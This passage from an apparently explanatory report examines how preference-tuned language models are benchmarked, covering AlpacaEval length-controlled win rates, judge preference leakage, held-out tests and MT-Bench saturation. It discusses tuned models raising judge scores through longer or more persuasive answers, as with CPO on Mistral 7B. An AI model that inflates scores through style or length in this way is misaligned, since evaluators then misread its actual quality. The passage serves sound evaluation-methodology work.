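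This detail lets readers notice problems they would miss with a single score. Among nine methods on Mistral 7B Instruct, CPO ranked second in raw win rate but eighth in LC win rate, and its answers averaged 3,245 characters. CPO also ranked first on Arena-Hard, which had no length correction in that comparison, and its answers there were about 50 percent longer than SimPO's.

Chen and colleagues used Mistral Large as a second judge, which also reduces the risk that a model has learned one judge's preferences, as can happen through preference leakage.

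More recent work gives AlpacaEval less weight. In 2025, Geng and colleagues treated it as one of several tests and compared models mainly by their average score. In a pilot experiment, they ran DPO on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with answers from weaker models. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 18.7 to 22.4, and its average over eight tests rose from 57.8 to 59.0. The AlpacaEval gain accounted for less than half a point of that 1.2-point increase, so most of the improvement came from tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, where a more persuasive style would not raise scores.

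In September 2026, Ferrara and colleagues reported added length as a main result, alongside the KL divergence from the reference model and a separate measure of quality. Readers can therefore see whether a model's answers are shorter because it got worse or because it barely changed.

Reporting more scores does not help if developers have tuned their model on all of them. For Tülu 3, released in late 2024, the Allen Institute for AI therefore held back some tests until the models were finished. This is a stronger safeguard than a length correction because it also guards against settings that scored well by luck, quirks of the judge and any other fit to the development tests. However, each set of tests can be used this way only once, since later developers will know the results.

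MT-Bench stopped being useful for comparing new methods early on. In the Mistral 7B Instruct trials by Meng and colleagues, GPT-4 graded the starting model and all nine tuned versions between 7.5 and 7.8, while their LC win rates ranged from 17.1 to 32.1. Researchers such as Norman, Rivera and Hughes still used MT-Bench in 2026, but to study judges. AlpacaEval 2.0 was still a common test in preference-tuning papers in 2025. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains its public table in 2026. AlpacaEval 2.0's baseline is a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023, whose score Storm-7B had matched by June 2024.
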